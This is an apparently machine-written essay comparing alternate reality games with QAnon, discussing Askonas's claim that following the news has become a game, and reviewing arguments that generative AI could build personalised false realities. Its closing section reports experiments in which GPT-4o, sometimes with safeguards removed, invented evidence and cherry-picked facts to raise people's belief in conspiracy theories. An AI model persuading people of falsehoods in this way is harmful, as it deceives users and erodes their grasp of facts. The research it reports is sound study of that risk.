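# Alternate reality games and QAnon as models of how AI could erode shared reality

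## Alternate reality games, QAnon and the designers' comparison

An alternate reality game (ARG) is a story told through clues on websites, on phone lines and in real places, which players solve together while playing as themselves. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory, later a political movement, that began in 2017 around cryptic message-board posts signed "Q". In 2020 several professional ARG designers wrote that QAnon looked uncomfortably like their own work. Two years later, Jon Askonas's *Reality Is Just a Game Now*, in The New Atlantis, extended their comparison to the way people follow the news. The underlying worry is that a society can lose its common picture of events, and some writers now expect AI to give each person a separate, machine-made reality. Arguments about AI that use the ARG comparison share any strengths and flaws it has.

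### How an alternate reality game runs

The standard example is The Beast, which Microsoft made in 2001 to promote Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* It began with a "rabbit hole", players' term for an odd detail that draws a person in. The film's poster credited Jeanine Salla as "Sentient Machine Therapist". A tip on the film site Ain't It Cool News then suggested Googling her name, and the sites that came up had received 25 million hits by the end of the day, according to Adrian Hon's *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* (2020). The tip was a plant, as the game's designers later partly admitted. Hon played The Beast as a student, helped to moderate its main forum and went on to design Perplex City, another well-known ARG.

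Salla's homepage led to more than twenty fictional sites and phone numbers from the year 2142, including police pages, lifestyle magazines and hacked blogs. Players had to find out who had killed a man named Evan Chan. They decoded messages hidden in lute tablature, collected clues from newspaper and television advertisements, and took calls and faxes from characters in the story. No individual could have done all this alone, as the designers intended. According to *QAnon looks like an alternate reality game* (2020), by Dan Hon, Adrian's brother and fellow moderator, the key bet behind the game was that thousands of strangers would organise themselves online to solve the puzzles if they were hard enough. One puzzle required a player to recognise a fragment of John Hancock's signature from the Declaration of Independence.

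Nearly 8,000 of the strangers joined a mailing list called the Cloudmakers, where they kept lists of loose ends, wrote guides for latecomers and tagged guesses "SPEC" in the subject line. Each solution led to another site or piece of plot. The hidden designers (game masters, or "puppetmasters" to the players) read the forum and adjusted the game. Sometimes the players got ahead of them. In *A Real Little Game* (2003), a study of the game's audience, Jane McGonigal describes an actor who went home from a live event with a clue that players in two other cities needed. Instead of waiting for the designers to notice, players wrote a program that split the guessing across many computers and recovered the missing third of a password by brute force.

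Throughout, the designers followed a rule that ARG makers call "This Is Not a Game", which means that nothing in the story may reveal that it is fiction. They tried to give every site its own look and register it under an invented name. The rule also applied to mistakes. When Perplex City players settled on a wrong answer, or a puzzle turned out to have no answer, Adrian Hon's team wrote new plot around the problem because a public correction would have broken the illusion. When one of these repairs worked, the team liked to say, "It's like we did it on purpose." If all goes well, the players reach the end of the plot, the mystery is resolved, and the designers reveal themselves as its makers.

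### QAnon

The first posts appeared in October 2017 on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan with a long history of racism and right-wing conspiracy theories. Their writer, Q, hinted at being a military officer in President Trump's inner circle. Bellingcat's *The Making of QAnon* (2021) showed that the earliest posts went unnoticed. Q found an audience with later ones, and 4chan users discovered the first posts only on 11 November. By the time Q fell silent, before the end of 2020, almost 5,000 of these "Q drops" had appeared, first on 4chan and then on its successors 8chan and 8kun.

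QAnon followers believed that a cabal of Satan-worshipping child abusers, drawn from the Democratic Party and the "deep state", ran the country's centres of power. They also believed that Trump was secretly fighting the cabal and that "the Storm" would one day bring mass arrests.

The drops stated very little of this plainly. They were mostly fragments and leading questions, which followers called breadcrumbs, and the people who worked them into a narrative called themselves bakers. Bakers published on YouTube, podcasts and Reddit, where QAnon boards had gathered some 30,000 members before the site closed them in 2018. Hugh Davies (2022) reports in *The Gamification of Conspiracy* that by the time of the move to 8kun, most followers no longer read the drops and instead followed one baker's version or another. QAnon followers joined the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021,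 many expecting the Storm. In *QAnon resembles the games I design*, Reed Berkowitz (2021) calls QAnon figures "pivotal actors" in the attack.

### What the designers saw

Adrian Hon noticed that nearly everyone who described finding QAnon said "I did my research". The research consisted of typing odd words into Google and following the results, which is how people had fallen into The Beast. Both also rewarded people in the same way. A person with an obscure skill or a free evening could find a connection nobody else had seen and become famous for it within the community. Bad theories did not hold the community back, because there were so many others. Hon told The New York Times in *Is QAnon the Most Dangerous Conspiracy Theory of the 21st Century?* (2020) that the process was Darwinian, in that out of a thousand wild ideas, the one that was a little more compelling or harder to disprove would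 spread.

Hon attributed the resemblance between QAnon and ARGs to convergent evolution, in which two unrelated lineages arrive at a similar form because they live in similar conditions. The condition here is an internet on which anyone can search, link and publish. He did not conclude that somebody had built QAnon as a game. "QAnon is not an ARG," he wrote, and he doubted that its creators even needed to know what one was. His claim is modest and does not depend on who Q was.

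Berkowitz, who designs games played in real places, started from an accident in one of his early games. Players went into a basement to find an easy clue, but three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The players decided that the arrow was the puzzle, took some tools lying nearby as confirmation, and were picking up crowbars to open the wall when the staff stepped in. Berkowitz says their reasoning was perfectly sensible but wrong from start to finish. This is apophenia, seeing meaningful connections in unrelated things, and it is a nuisance for ARG designers because it leads players off the plot.

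Berkowitz argues that QAnon consists entirely of finding patterns that aren't there. He calls it a game seen in a mirror, with no plot to rejoin and no puzzle behind the clues. His earlier essay *A Game Designer's Analysis of QAnon* (2020) calls the mechanism "guided apophenia". Someone picks a conclusion in advance, then points at unrelated events and invites people to discover it for themselves. One set of drops told followers that the cabal gave itself away through symbols such as owls and horned skulls. Followers searched hundreds of pictures of musicians and politicians they already disliked, and found some. Because they had searched for the symbols themselves, the conclusion felt like their own.

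The designers disagree about the word "guided". Berkowitz describes puppetmasters steering people towards a propaganda message, while Dan Hon saw no designer, no writers' room and nobody in charge. The owl example supports Berkowitz on the drops, since Q did name what to look for. It supports him less when bakers worked from other bakers, each with an audience to keep, and by most accounts this produced the bulk of QAnon's material.

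The game scholar Davies argues that QAnon actually began as an ARG. During 2016 and 2017, 4chan's /pol/ board hosted several supposed insiders, including FBI-Anon, CIA-Anon and White House Insider Anon. Davies cites an ARG designer who says that readers knew these were invented and enjoyed them anyway. Q looked like another of these insiders. Then in November 2017 two 4chan moderators took the posts to YouTube personalities, and the posts spread to Facebook, where older users who missed the forum's irony took them as fact. Davies calls the result "dark play", a term for games in which some participants do not know that they are playing. This history of the forum is plausible, but the evidence for what early readers thought is mostly one designer's testimony, and Davies concedes that nobody can be sure what the posts were for without knowing who wrote them.

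Justin Bortnick's *Dangerous Games* (2021) focuses more on technique. Bortnick, who has also designed ARGs, notes that players sometimes think of a better idea than the game master's, and that the game master can quietly add it to the story. A political operator could do the same with a crowd's theories, and the crowd would accept the result more readily because it came from them. Bortnick connects this with what the researchers Alicia Wanless and Michael Berk call participatory propaganda, in which the targets remake the message and pass it on. He presents this tactic as a possibility and does not show that Q worked this way. Adrian Hon, whom he quotes, sees only a "family resemblance" between ARGs and disinformation, since so few people ever played an ARG.

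### Play and sincere belief

The obvious objection to the comparison is that ARG players know they are playing, and McGonigal's study is the best evidence that they do. Journalists in 2001 worried that The Beast would fool people, but she found that players acted as if they believed because it made the game better. Two weeks in, one player looked up who had registered the game's websites and posted a list of 22, including 16 that nobody had yet reached by solving puzzles. Other players were annoyed and asked people not to look behind the scenes. In a more revealing episode, the designers set up an email account in the name of a real Microsoft employee, leaked hints to the password and waited for a frenzy. Several players got in, but none of them told the others. The lead designer, Elan Lee, supposed that they thought they had accidentally done something real and backed off.

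QAnon followers who thought they had found something real acted on it. Some read a coded threat to a California school fair into a tweet by James Comey, the former FBI director, and rang the school, the police and the FBI. The organisers cancelled the fair because they feared believers would turn up to guard it. Other followers swamped emergency lines with false reports of enemies starting wildfires. Berkowitz observes that ARG players do not report fictional crimes to the police. Adrian Hon considers this the crucial difference, because a person who truly believes that a pizza parlour is trafficking children, and that the authorities are complicit, will think almost any action justified.

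That settles the matter for the people who picked up the phone, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. The philosopher Neil Levy proposed in 2022 that much conspiracy talk is "serious play", in which people entertain a theory because it is absorbing, without quite believing it. Some of the evidence on QAnon fits this. Davies cites a 2018 analysis of QAnon posts on Reddit by the news site Vox, which found that most participants were fairly casual and came for the fun and the company. Davies also describes followers who shifted between irony and earnestness depending on the setting. But *This Is Not a Game* (2020), an essay in the magazine Real Life on conspiracy theories as ARGs, finds less irony in QAnon than in the wider far right, and points to a church that read the Bible through Q's posts.

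Posts cannot show what their writers privately believe, so neither side can claim to know what the silent majority believes. McGonigal's evidence has a similar limit, since it comes largely from the Cloudmakers, the keenest few thousand of an audience she puts at over a million. Dan Hon doubts that the distinction between believing and playing matters much to the experience, because players want to believe while they play and get the same thrill from being the secret hero as believers do. If he is right, the comparison explains why people stay in QAnon whether or not they believe it, but not why some of them acted on it.

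### Answers, endings and corrections

Shortly after The Beast ended, a vocal minority of Cloudmakers, a group of its players, proposed to solve the attacks of 11 September 2001. The moderators, including Dan Hon, shut the idea down. They said the players' sense of power came from a puzzle that somebody had designed for them to solve, and the attacks were not a designed game with an answer.

Even in a real game, though, solving a puzzle and inventing one can feel the same to players. McGonigal once invited Elan Lee, who had designed The Beast, to play a street game in Seattle. His team found a heap of junk that had nothing to do with the game beside a sign reading "Assembly Required", and spent twenty minutes arranging it. When one of the game's actors turned up, they took this as proof that they had got the arrangement right.

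So the games and QAnon differ less in how players think than in how wrong answers affect the people in charge. Perplex City's designers had to lead players to a buried treasure worth $200,000 before the money ran out, and every false trail put that at risk. Q had no budget or known timetable, and misreadings kept followers busy at no expense to Q. Players always get through material faster than a team can write it, Dan Hon says, but QAnon could use anything already online. It also didn't need an ending. On 6 January the crowd came with phones streaming, as players do for a finale, but nobody had planned one. Four months later, with Biden in office and Q silent, Berkowitz suspected that QAnon wasn't over.

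ARGs also differ from QAnon in that their staff correct players, and they do so more than the rule of silence suggests. Berkowitz's staff stepped in to protect the basement wall. When Beast players traced a website's owner and phoned or visited that person, the moderators told them this was not part of the game. QAnon had no comparable moderators and no "SPEC" tag, and because so many theories came from followers, there was often no author to retract them.

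But designers can persuade only people who accept that there is a designer. In the late 1980s, the artist Joseph Matheny began Ong's Hat, a forerunner of the ARG. He spread documents about an interdimensional cult in New Jersey through libraries, bulletin boards and, later, radio shows. Some participants believed the conspiracy was real. When Matheny broke character and told them it was a game, they accused him of spreading disinformation or running a mind-control experiment. After threats and attempted break-ins, he shut it down in 2001.

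## Askonas's argument that following the news has become a game

Adrian Hon compared ARGs only with QAnon, but he attributed the resemblance to the internet, which everyone who follows the news online also uses. Jon Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America, extended the comparison to following the news in the Spring 2022 issue of The New Atlantis. His essay, printed as "Life in an Alternate Reality Game", is the second in the series "Reality: A Post-Mortem".

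The series is about the loss of consensus reality. Its introduction, *What Happened to Consensus Reality?* in The New Atlantis, defines consensus reality as a shared sense of facts, expectations and concepts about the world. Askonas thinks that people don't arrive at it naturally, that powerful institutions held it together in postwar America, and that it began to break up before social media existed. He therefore expects little from fact-checking or content moderation, and thinks attempts to restore the consensus by force are bound to fail.

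In the second essay, Askonas contrasts 11 September 2001, when most Americans watched the same few television anchors for days, with the pandemic, when they no longer followed the same broadcast. He is most puzzled that so many people seem to enjoy the division. Confirmation bias explains why someone believes a convenient headline, but not the delight of finding one, which he compares to seeing one's team score.

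### Points, groups and too many facts

Askonas argues that posting online leads people to score facts by how much attention each would bring them, and that they tend to ignore facts that would bring little. In his example, the restoration of the state and local tax deduction, an American tax break worth billions of dollars, caused far less excitement on Twitter and in The New York Times than the "Tax the Rich" dress worn by the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The deduction gave conservatives a small point about liberal hypocrisy and gave liberals nothing, whereas the dress scored points with many audiences at once.

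Askonas grants that sensationalism is as old as news, but says it is now profitable to be sensational for a niche audience. He cites two writers on the newsletter platform Substack, Freddie de Boer and Charlie Warzel, who found that posts about the day's Twitter quarrels brought in clicks and subscribers, while readers largely ignored calmer posts. Askonas calls this a natural experiment, but the evidence is only two writers' accounts of their own newsletters.

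Scores matter more when a group is building a story together and gives status to whoever advances it. Askonas mentions a QAnon follower who told a journalist how much he enjoyed writing his "stories" after his children had gone to sleep. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies online media, stressed participation before the game designers did, in a 2019 essay on QAnon and "the Unreal" for MIT's Journal of Design and Science. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, summarised the essay as treating QAnon as a hazardous new form of participatory civics and digital storytelling. Zuckerman set QAnon in a political moment when authoritarian nationalism was returning and every established norm seemed negotiable. Askonas puts more weight on how the media work and earn money, conditions that could easily outlast the politics of 2019.

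Most people who follow the news never contribute a theory. Askonas replies that ARGs also have casual followers, who watch while others solve the puzzles. He adds that people who avoid the news altogether will still pick up a game from friends and family who play. That may be true, but it describes ordinary social influence, and people influenced in this way aren't solving anything.

His argument also depends on the number of facts available. An ARG designer plants a limited number of clues, whereas someone following the news can use Google to find support for almost any story. In *What Was the Fact?*, a 2023 essay in the same series, Askonas made the stronger claim that facts are losing their power because there are so many of them.

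Askonas uses this argument to explain why fact-checking is weak. In 2016 a man took a rifle to a pizza restaurant in Washington to rescue children he believed were held by a sex-trafficking ring involving Hillary Clinton. He was shocked to find that the building had no basement. The discovery ruled out one version of the story, but belief in a child-abusing elite survived and became central to QAnon. Askonas thinks debunking generally removes a small set of claims and leaves the main story in place.

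The example doesn't support Askonas's next claim, that the interpretations of people who follow the news are "more or less up for grabs". He reasons that an interpretation can be true or false only if a puzzle has one right answer or some authority to settle it, as J. K. Rowling does for Harry Potter fans, whereas people who follow the news are trying to solve the world. But the world can have right answers without having an author, and one of them is that the restaurant had no basement. Askonas partly concedes this later in the essay, where he writes that the real world "still exerts hard pressure" on what people will accept.

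### Did broadcasting produce agreement?

People gossiped and formed factions long before the internet, but Askonas argues that "in an age of alternate realities, narratives do not converge," and he attributes the change to the economics of media. Broadcasters lived on advertising to mass audiences, which left room for only a few narratives at a time, perhaps only one, whereas targeted media can profit from many. A newsletter writer does best by catering to one viewpoint day after day, and platforms already fit advertisements, feeds and film recommendations to people with similar tastes. Askonas asks why platforms should not do the same with a person's "model of reality".

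Askonas expects the objection that the broadcast consensus was itself biased, and he accepts that journalists and spin doctors manipulated it. His argument only requires that the mass media eventually settled on a narrative, whatever it was. This reply is consistent, since he claims only that people shared the old picture, and they could have shared an inaccurate one.

When three networks dominated American television, broadcasters may well have converged on a single account of events, but on some of the biggest stories much of their audience did not believe it. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) put old American poll questions to new samples in the original wording. In December 1966, 50% of respondents thought that more than one person was responsible for President Kennedy's assassination, compared with 56% in 2021. In 1970,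 44% believed in a national conspiracy to kill police officers, compared with 16% in 2021.

Askonas concedes that the old consensus had gaps, such as the newsletters of the radical right and the left's homemade magazines. He argues that such material used to be hard to find and is now easy to find, and he calls the result "redpilling", an internet term from the film *The Matrix*. A person reads primary sources, or reports from people they trust, about an event they care about and forms a view. They then find that the mainstream account is the direct opposite of that view. Further digging makes them more cynical, until the whole mainstream media looks dishonest and they never fully trust it again. Askonas thinks such moments are becoming more frequent, and his examples include the 2016 election, the George Floyd protests and the pandemic lockdowns.

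This is a recognisable account of how people lose trust, but it fits both people who have caught the press in a real mistake and people who, like Berkowitz's players with their crowbars, have found a pattern that isn't there.

The account also depends on speed, because Askonas thinks the old media could not produce such shocks in real time. *Repetition, Rumination, and Determinism* (Bimo, 2026) questions that emphasis for QAnon. After analysing 4,966 Q drops, Bimo argues that the movement's sense of time rests on repetition, rumination and determinism. This suggests that people keep going over the same material, which is closer to the patient work of an ARG forum than to a sudden conversion.

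### How far the word "game" stretches

Askonas names three conditions under which the media will begin to work as if everyone were playing an ARG. There must be powerful stories that connect separate, doubtful ideas that much of a community already accepts. People need forums where they can earn status or money by presenting evidence or advancing the story. They also need tools, such as Google, for finding facts that fit the story.

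A conspiracy forum meets all three conditions. A nineteenth-century party newspaper met the condition about stories and perhaps, through its letters page, a little of the one about forums, but its readers had nothing like a search engine. The conditions therefore separate the present from older partisanship if they are applied strictly, but Askonas often applies them loosely. He counts MSNBC and talk radio among the media where these habits thrive, although a television audience has no forum or puzzle unless it goes online afterwards. He also writes that a person can join an alternate reality simply by engaging with one "in any way". By that standard, nearly everyone who follows the news would count as a player, and the word "game" would add little to "partisan".

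Askonas's defence is that the change is a matter of degree. He writes that it is "fairly subtle" in most of the media, and that Americans are not "all the way into Wonderland, or even close to it yet". The comparison is therefore most useful for understanding people who post, research and build on one another's theories, and much less useful for understanding people who only watch.

Askonas describes people who were devastated by a presidential election and came to believe that good guys were secretly working to bring down the bad guys. He then asks whether these people believed in the Steele dossier, a since-discredited set of reports that claimed to show collusion between Trump and Russia, or in "Stop the Steal", the campaign that falsely claimed Trump had won in 2020. The description fits both groups, but only because it omits the differences between them, including that a mob of "Stop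 the Steal" supporters stormed the Capitol.

Askonas sees a "troubling family resemblance" between, for instance, the conspiracy outlet Infowars and Trump-era CNN, which he thinks share heroes, villains, plotlines and satisfying reveals. He says he is not drawing a moral equivalence or claiming that everyone has lost touch with reality to the same degree. The resemblance is easy to accept, but most popular storytelling has the same features, and they don't show that the two audiences weigh evidence in the same way.

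### What surveys show about belief

Askonas supports his argument with examples but no measurements. He gives no number even for his caveat that "the realm of pure fantasy remains that of a small fringe", and the size of the fringe depends heavily on how pollsters ask. When Uscinski and colleagues asked Americans "Are you a believer in QANON?", 5% said yes in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021, a statistically insignificant change. PRRI, an American institute that polls on religion and politics, found more than twice as many believers. Its report *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* put the share at 14% in March 2021 and 18% a year later. The campaign group FFRF reported that PRRI's figure had reached 23% by 2023.

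PRRI's count is higher because it asks people whether they agree with three statements that don't mention Q: that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, the media and finance; that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders; and that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. PRRI counts people who generally agree with these statements as believers, even if they have never heard of a Q drop.

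Agreement with the statements also rose by different amounts. Agreement that a storm is coming rose from 20% in March 2021 to 27% a year later, though someone who only expected a landslide at the next election might agree with that statement. Agreement with the statement about the Satan-worshippers went from 16% across the four 2021 surveys pooled in PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs and Believers* to 18% in March 2022.

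The two sets of figures are compatible. Uscinski and colleagues ran their last poll two months after PRRI's first, so belief could have been flat until 2021 and grown afterwards. The ideas were always more popular than the QAnon label. In both October 2020 and May 2021, about a third of the Americans Uscinski and colleagues polled agreed that elites in government and Hollywood were running a massive child sex-trafficking racket.

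Over longer periods, Uscinski and colleagues found no general rise in conspiracy belief. Of 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims that they tracked in the United States, seven gained believers, 17 lost them and 22 showed no significant change. In six European countries, belief increased in only one of 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018, with Holocaust denial in Sweden rising from 1% to 3%. A general measure of Americans' tendency to see plots behind events was no higher in 2021 than in 2012. The researchers could repeat only questions from earlier polls, and they could not rule out that conspiracy-minded people had become less willing to answer surveys. Change Research's *The New American Mythology* classed 36% of American voters as "deep conspiracy believers" in 2025, but a single poll cannot show a trend.

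One of these results bears on Askonas's view of debunking. Belief that Trump colluded with Russia to rig the 2016 election fell from 41% in July 2019 to 34% in May 2021. Askonas counts this among the big stories that people were playing along with. A third of Americans still believed it, so he is right that such stories are durable, but they can lose believers.

The surveys don't test Askonas's central claim, which is about how people follow the news. Someone can chase points and plotlines all day without believing any conspiracy theory. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure whether rival audiences pay attention to the same events less often than they did forty years ago, and Askonas doesn't offer that comparison.

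### Askonas's later view of QAnon and AI

In 2022 Askonas followed Hon in tracing QAnon to the structure of online life, but three years later he put economic loss first. *The New Control Society* (Askonas, 2025), the sixth essay of the series, calls QAnon a "factually distorted but spiritually true fable" for Americans left worse off by globalisation. They know they have lost something and whom they blame, but not how it happened. QAnon therefore blames Bill Gates or George Soros for decisions that countless consultants, tax lawyers and nonprofit executives actually made.

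Askonas also connects conspiracy belief on the right with growing loneliness. PRRI's 2022 survey offers mixed support. QAnon believers named 4.1 people with whom they discussed important matters, only slightly fewer than the 4.4 named by those who completely rejected QAnon's ideas. But 22% of believers talked about politics with none of these people, compared with 6% of rejecters.

In the 2025 essay, Askonas also complicates the claim that narratives no longer converge. He pairs the familiar story of a fractured society with another in which everything is becoming the same. Coffee shops from Sydney to Cleveland share the same light bulbs and marble counters, and professional basketball players now take most of their shots from the same few places. Both stories can be true if things are converging in form. Rival audiences could follow different heroes and villains through the same kind of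 plot, much as he had said of Infowars and CNN.

Askonas's 2022 essay covers recommendation systems but not generative AI. He warns that people who accept a platform's recommendations, or train it on their preferences, "are being formatted" by it. The systems he has in mind select and rank material for groups of similar users. He also thinks the games grow more powerful as more of a person's friends play, so groups of people still share the realities he describes, even if society as a whole no longer does.

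By 2025 Askonas was writing about large language models, but mainly as instruments of power. He expects regulators and managers to use them to enforce rules at a scale human staff never could, and technologists to use them to connect computer systems without a human programmer. He predicts a struggle between the two groups. He does not discuss models that write a different version of events for each reader. If regulation leaves a few companies in control of the main models, he thinks the internet could even become more centralised, as computing was in the mainframe age, when every user depended on one central machine.

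## The argument that generative AI could give each person a separate reality

The realities Askonas describes have many inhabitants, who build them together. Other writers expect generative AI to produce realities with one inhabitant each. None of them sets out the whole argument, but between them they supply four steps:

1. A convincing false world needs artefacts such as documents and videos, characters, and replies to its audience.
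2. Generative AI supplies all three cheaply.
3. AI can fit them to one person.
4. People will believe the result.

The first two steps come mainly from Eric Horvitz's *On the Horizon* (2022). Emilio Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), Sinead Bovell's *The Post-Reality Era* and Kate Crawford's *Welcome to the Psychopolitics of AI* narrow the audience to one person. Most of these writers assume that people will believe what they are shown. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023) that people would believe it because they listen to those they feel close to, and AI can imitate closeness.

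Harari and Bovell mention QAnon briefly, while Horvitz, Ferrara and Crawford don't mention it, and none of the five discusses ARGs. The comparison with games is therefore a separate claim, and the argument about AI could be right even if the comparison is wrong.

### Synthetic histories

Deepfakes are machine-made images, video or audio that pass for recordings of real people and events. When Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote about them, they had so far been released one at a time, but he expected propagandists to start arranging them in sequences. He calls the result a "synthetic history". In his basic example, a propagandist makes two deepfakes, dates them to the time between two real events, and releases them so that they seem to explain how the first event led to the second. A staged real-world incident then completes the story.

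The propagandist watches how the public reacts and adds more items, including backdated ones. They can test several versions on small groups first. They can also leave versions in obscure parts of the internet, then promote whichever fits later events and delete the others. Horvitz cites the precedent of a false story linking American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to bioweapons. The story sat on YouTube, in a Russian television series, from November 2021 until Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. Ten news sites under Russian control or influence then cited it as a finding "from last year".

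Horvitz also expected deepfakes that could hold a conversation. An impostor on a video call would greet people, nod and perhaps vote, with a human ready to take over if the conversation became difficult. He imagined software that would plan a whole synthetic history, using a goal, a budget and recent news to search for the false explanation most likely to persuade people.

ARG designers would find most of this work familiar, because they also revise a story as its audience reacts. Perplex City's team did this when players settled on a wrong answer. But a game master eventually admits to having made up the story, and a propagandist has no reason to do that.

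The audience Horvitz describes is also more passive. It receives an explanation, whereas ARG players and QAnon followers worked out their own, so Horvitz's account fits conventional propaganda better than it fits QAnon.

QAnon fits poorly with the claim that a false world needs a supply of artefacts, because its followers used material that was already online and answered one another's questions. AI could relieve the shortage of new material that ARG designers face, but QAnon never had that shortage. A false world with only one person in it would, because nobody else is there to find clues or reply. The case for needing AI is therefore weak for a crowd but much stronger for a person alone.

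### What AI makes cheap

Researchers used a language model to write Q drops before ChatGPT existed. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. According to Vice, the researchers showed GPT-3 six of Q's messages and asked for more from "a government insider". GPT-3 easily matched the style, but CSET could not say how Q's followers would respond.

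Two years later Harari predicted that AI might soon write the sacred texts of new cults, as humans had written the Q drops. Using AI this way would save a cult like QAnon very little work, because followers, rather than Q, wrote most of its material.

Harari's more important argument is that AI can form close relationships with millions of people and use those relationships to change their opinions. He says arguing back is pointless because nobody can persuade a bot. No propagandist could afford to hire a patient human companion for every member of the public. If AI makes false worlds cheaper to sustain, it does so mainly by lowering the cost of replying to each person.

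### From a shared feed to a private world

Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had already warned of "personalized synthetic realities" in *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?* (2024). By this he means a coherent, partly machine-made information environment fitted to one person's preferences, weaknesses and existing beliefs. His 2026 paper describes synthetic reality as a stack of four layers:

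- Content is the forged material itself, such as a photograph of a meeting that never happened.
- Identity is the apparent people behind the material, including cloned voices and invented witnesses whose accounts stay consistent for months.
- Interaction is dialogue in which a system finds out what someone doubts, adapts its arguments and draws them in further.
- Institutions are the courts, banks, newspapers and election offices that have to check all this, using methods designed for a time when forgery was expensive.

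The first three layers closely match the artefacts, characters and replies of a game. The institutional layer has no equivalent in an ARG, and Ferrara expects the damage to appear mostly there. He points out that correcting a falsehood used to depend on the rebuttal reaching the same audience. If propagandists send different stories to many small groups, a correction will miss some people who saw the claim and reach others who never saw it.

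Ferrara's real cases show that forgeries can work, but none shows anyone living in a false world made for them. In early 2024, fraudsters in Hong Kong staged a video meeting with fake senior colleagues and persuaded an employee to transfer large sums, but the employee only had to believe in that one meeting. In New Hampshire, robocalls in a well-known politician's voice discouraged people from voting in a primary. Ferrara's other examples are sexual deepfakes, forged receipts and malicious model files.

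Ferrara also describes an outcome that would undermine the argument's last step. As forgeries multiply, people may stop trusting any digital evidence, even when it is true. This is the "paradox" in his title. People would then lose their shared picture of events because they doubted the evidence, without each coming to believe in a separate reality.

Bovell, who writes about technology and the future, contrasts chatbots with social media feeds, which differ from person to person but select from a common pool of posts. She groups QAnon with social media because anyone could in principle open the posts behind it, read the comments and object. A chatbot instead writes the story, the examples and the emotional framing for one user. A belief can then form around text that exists only in that user's chat history, and nobody else can challenge it until the user acts.

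The distinction is a good one, but Bovell's own example shows how easily private text becomes public. She describes an influencer with more than 700,000 followers who released a chatbot as a spiritual guide that "remembers" Atlantis. His followers wrote "It knows things" in the comments on his posts, where Bovell could read them. A private chat can meet two of Askonas's three conditions, those about stories and tools, but it has no forum where a person can earn status, so people who want an audience for their discoveries will have to share them outside the chat.

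Crawford goes further than Bovell, saying that AI already projects realities for "an audience of one". She calls the result "disjunctive realism", a state in which incompatible realities exist side by side. Her evidence is that two people who ask ChatGPT the same question get different answers. But answers can differ in wording and still agree on the facts, and she gives no example of contradictory answers.

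*AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, another essay in The New Atlantis, contains both Crawford's worry and a reply to it. It describes each of us as living in a "game-like universe" of feeds and recommendations, but argues that these systems model types of people rather than individuals. This is less true of a chatbot, which can respond to whatever the user has just typed.

Knowing more about a user seems to make a chatbot only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that personalising a chatbot's arguments moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The number of checkable factual claims mattered far more, explaining 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

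Other results are mixed. GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponents, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Hackenburg's comparison also leaves out the important fact that a chatbot with no profile of its user still replies to what that user says.

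### The medbed video

When a QAnon theme did appear in a prominent AI-generated video, the video went to everyone at once. PetaPixel's *President Trump Deletes AI-Generated News Report About 'Medbeds'* (2025) reports that Donald Trump posted it on Truth Social on the night of 27 September 2025. The video imitated a Fox News segment presented by his daughter-in-law, Lara Trump (Liptak and O'Sullivan, *Trump shares apparent AI video promoting 'medbed' conspiracy theory*, 2025). In it, an AI version of Trump promised every American a "medbed card" and access to new hospitals. Medbeds are imaginary devices said to cure any illness, and some QAnon followers had long expected Trump to release them.

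The video wasn't labeled as AI-generated, and Trump deleted it without explanation, according to The Standard's *Internet outrage over Trumps AI MedBed conspiracy video*. PolitiFact reports that when a journalist asked what Trump meant by it, his press secretary replied that he likes to share memes and videos.

Users had saved copies, which kept circulating. DW's *Fact check* (2025) pointed out a doctor's fused fingers and a presenter whose mouth didn't match her words. DW also examined a "confidential" memo that one user had posted as proof that governments had hidden the cure. The memo was dated 3 March 1887 and had the signature of a health minister who never existed. Meanwhile, a website was selling "Trump MedBed" gold cards for up to $4,999.

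Noelle Cook, who studies conspiracy believers, asked in The Standard's report how anyone could bring people back to "a shared reality" while those in power strung them along. Like her question, most of this episode concerns political authority. AI supplied the video and its two familiar characters, but the video couldn't reply to anyone and nobody had tailored it to a particular viewer. It spread widely through the president's account. Journalists could expose it because everybody had seen the same clip, and people then extended the story with their own forgeries and merchandise.

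### Whether people believe a chatbot

There is much better evidence that people will believe what AI tells them than that it will give them separate worlds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again.

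The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Standard GPT-4o had similar effects, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. On average, arguing for the truth changed belief about as much as promoting the theory did, but it produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

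In these two experiments, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In the third, they told it to use only accurate arguments, which cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points and left the fall at 11. Sometimes GPT-4o began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to promote. When it promoted a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. QAnon's bakers worked similarly, so a rule against false statements would not have stopped them.

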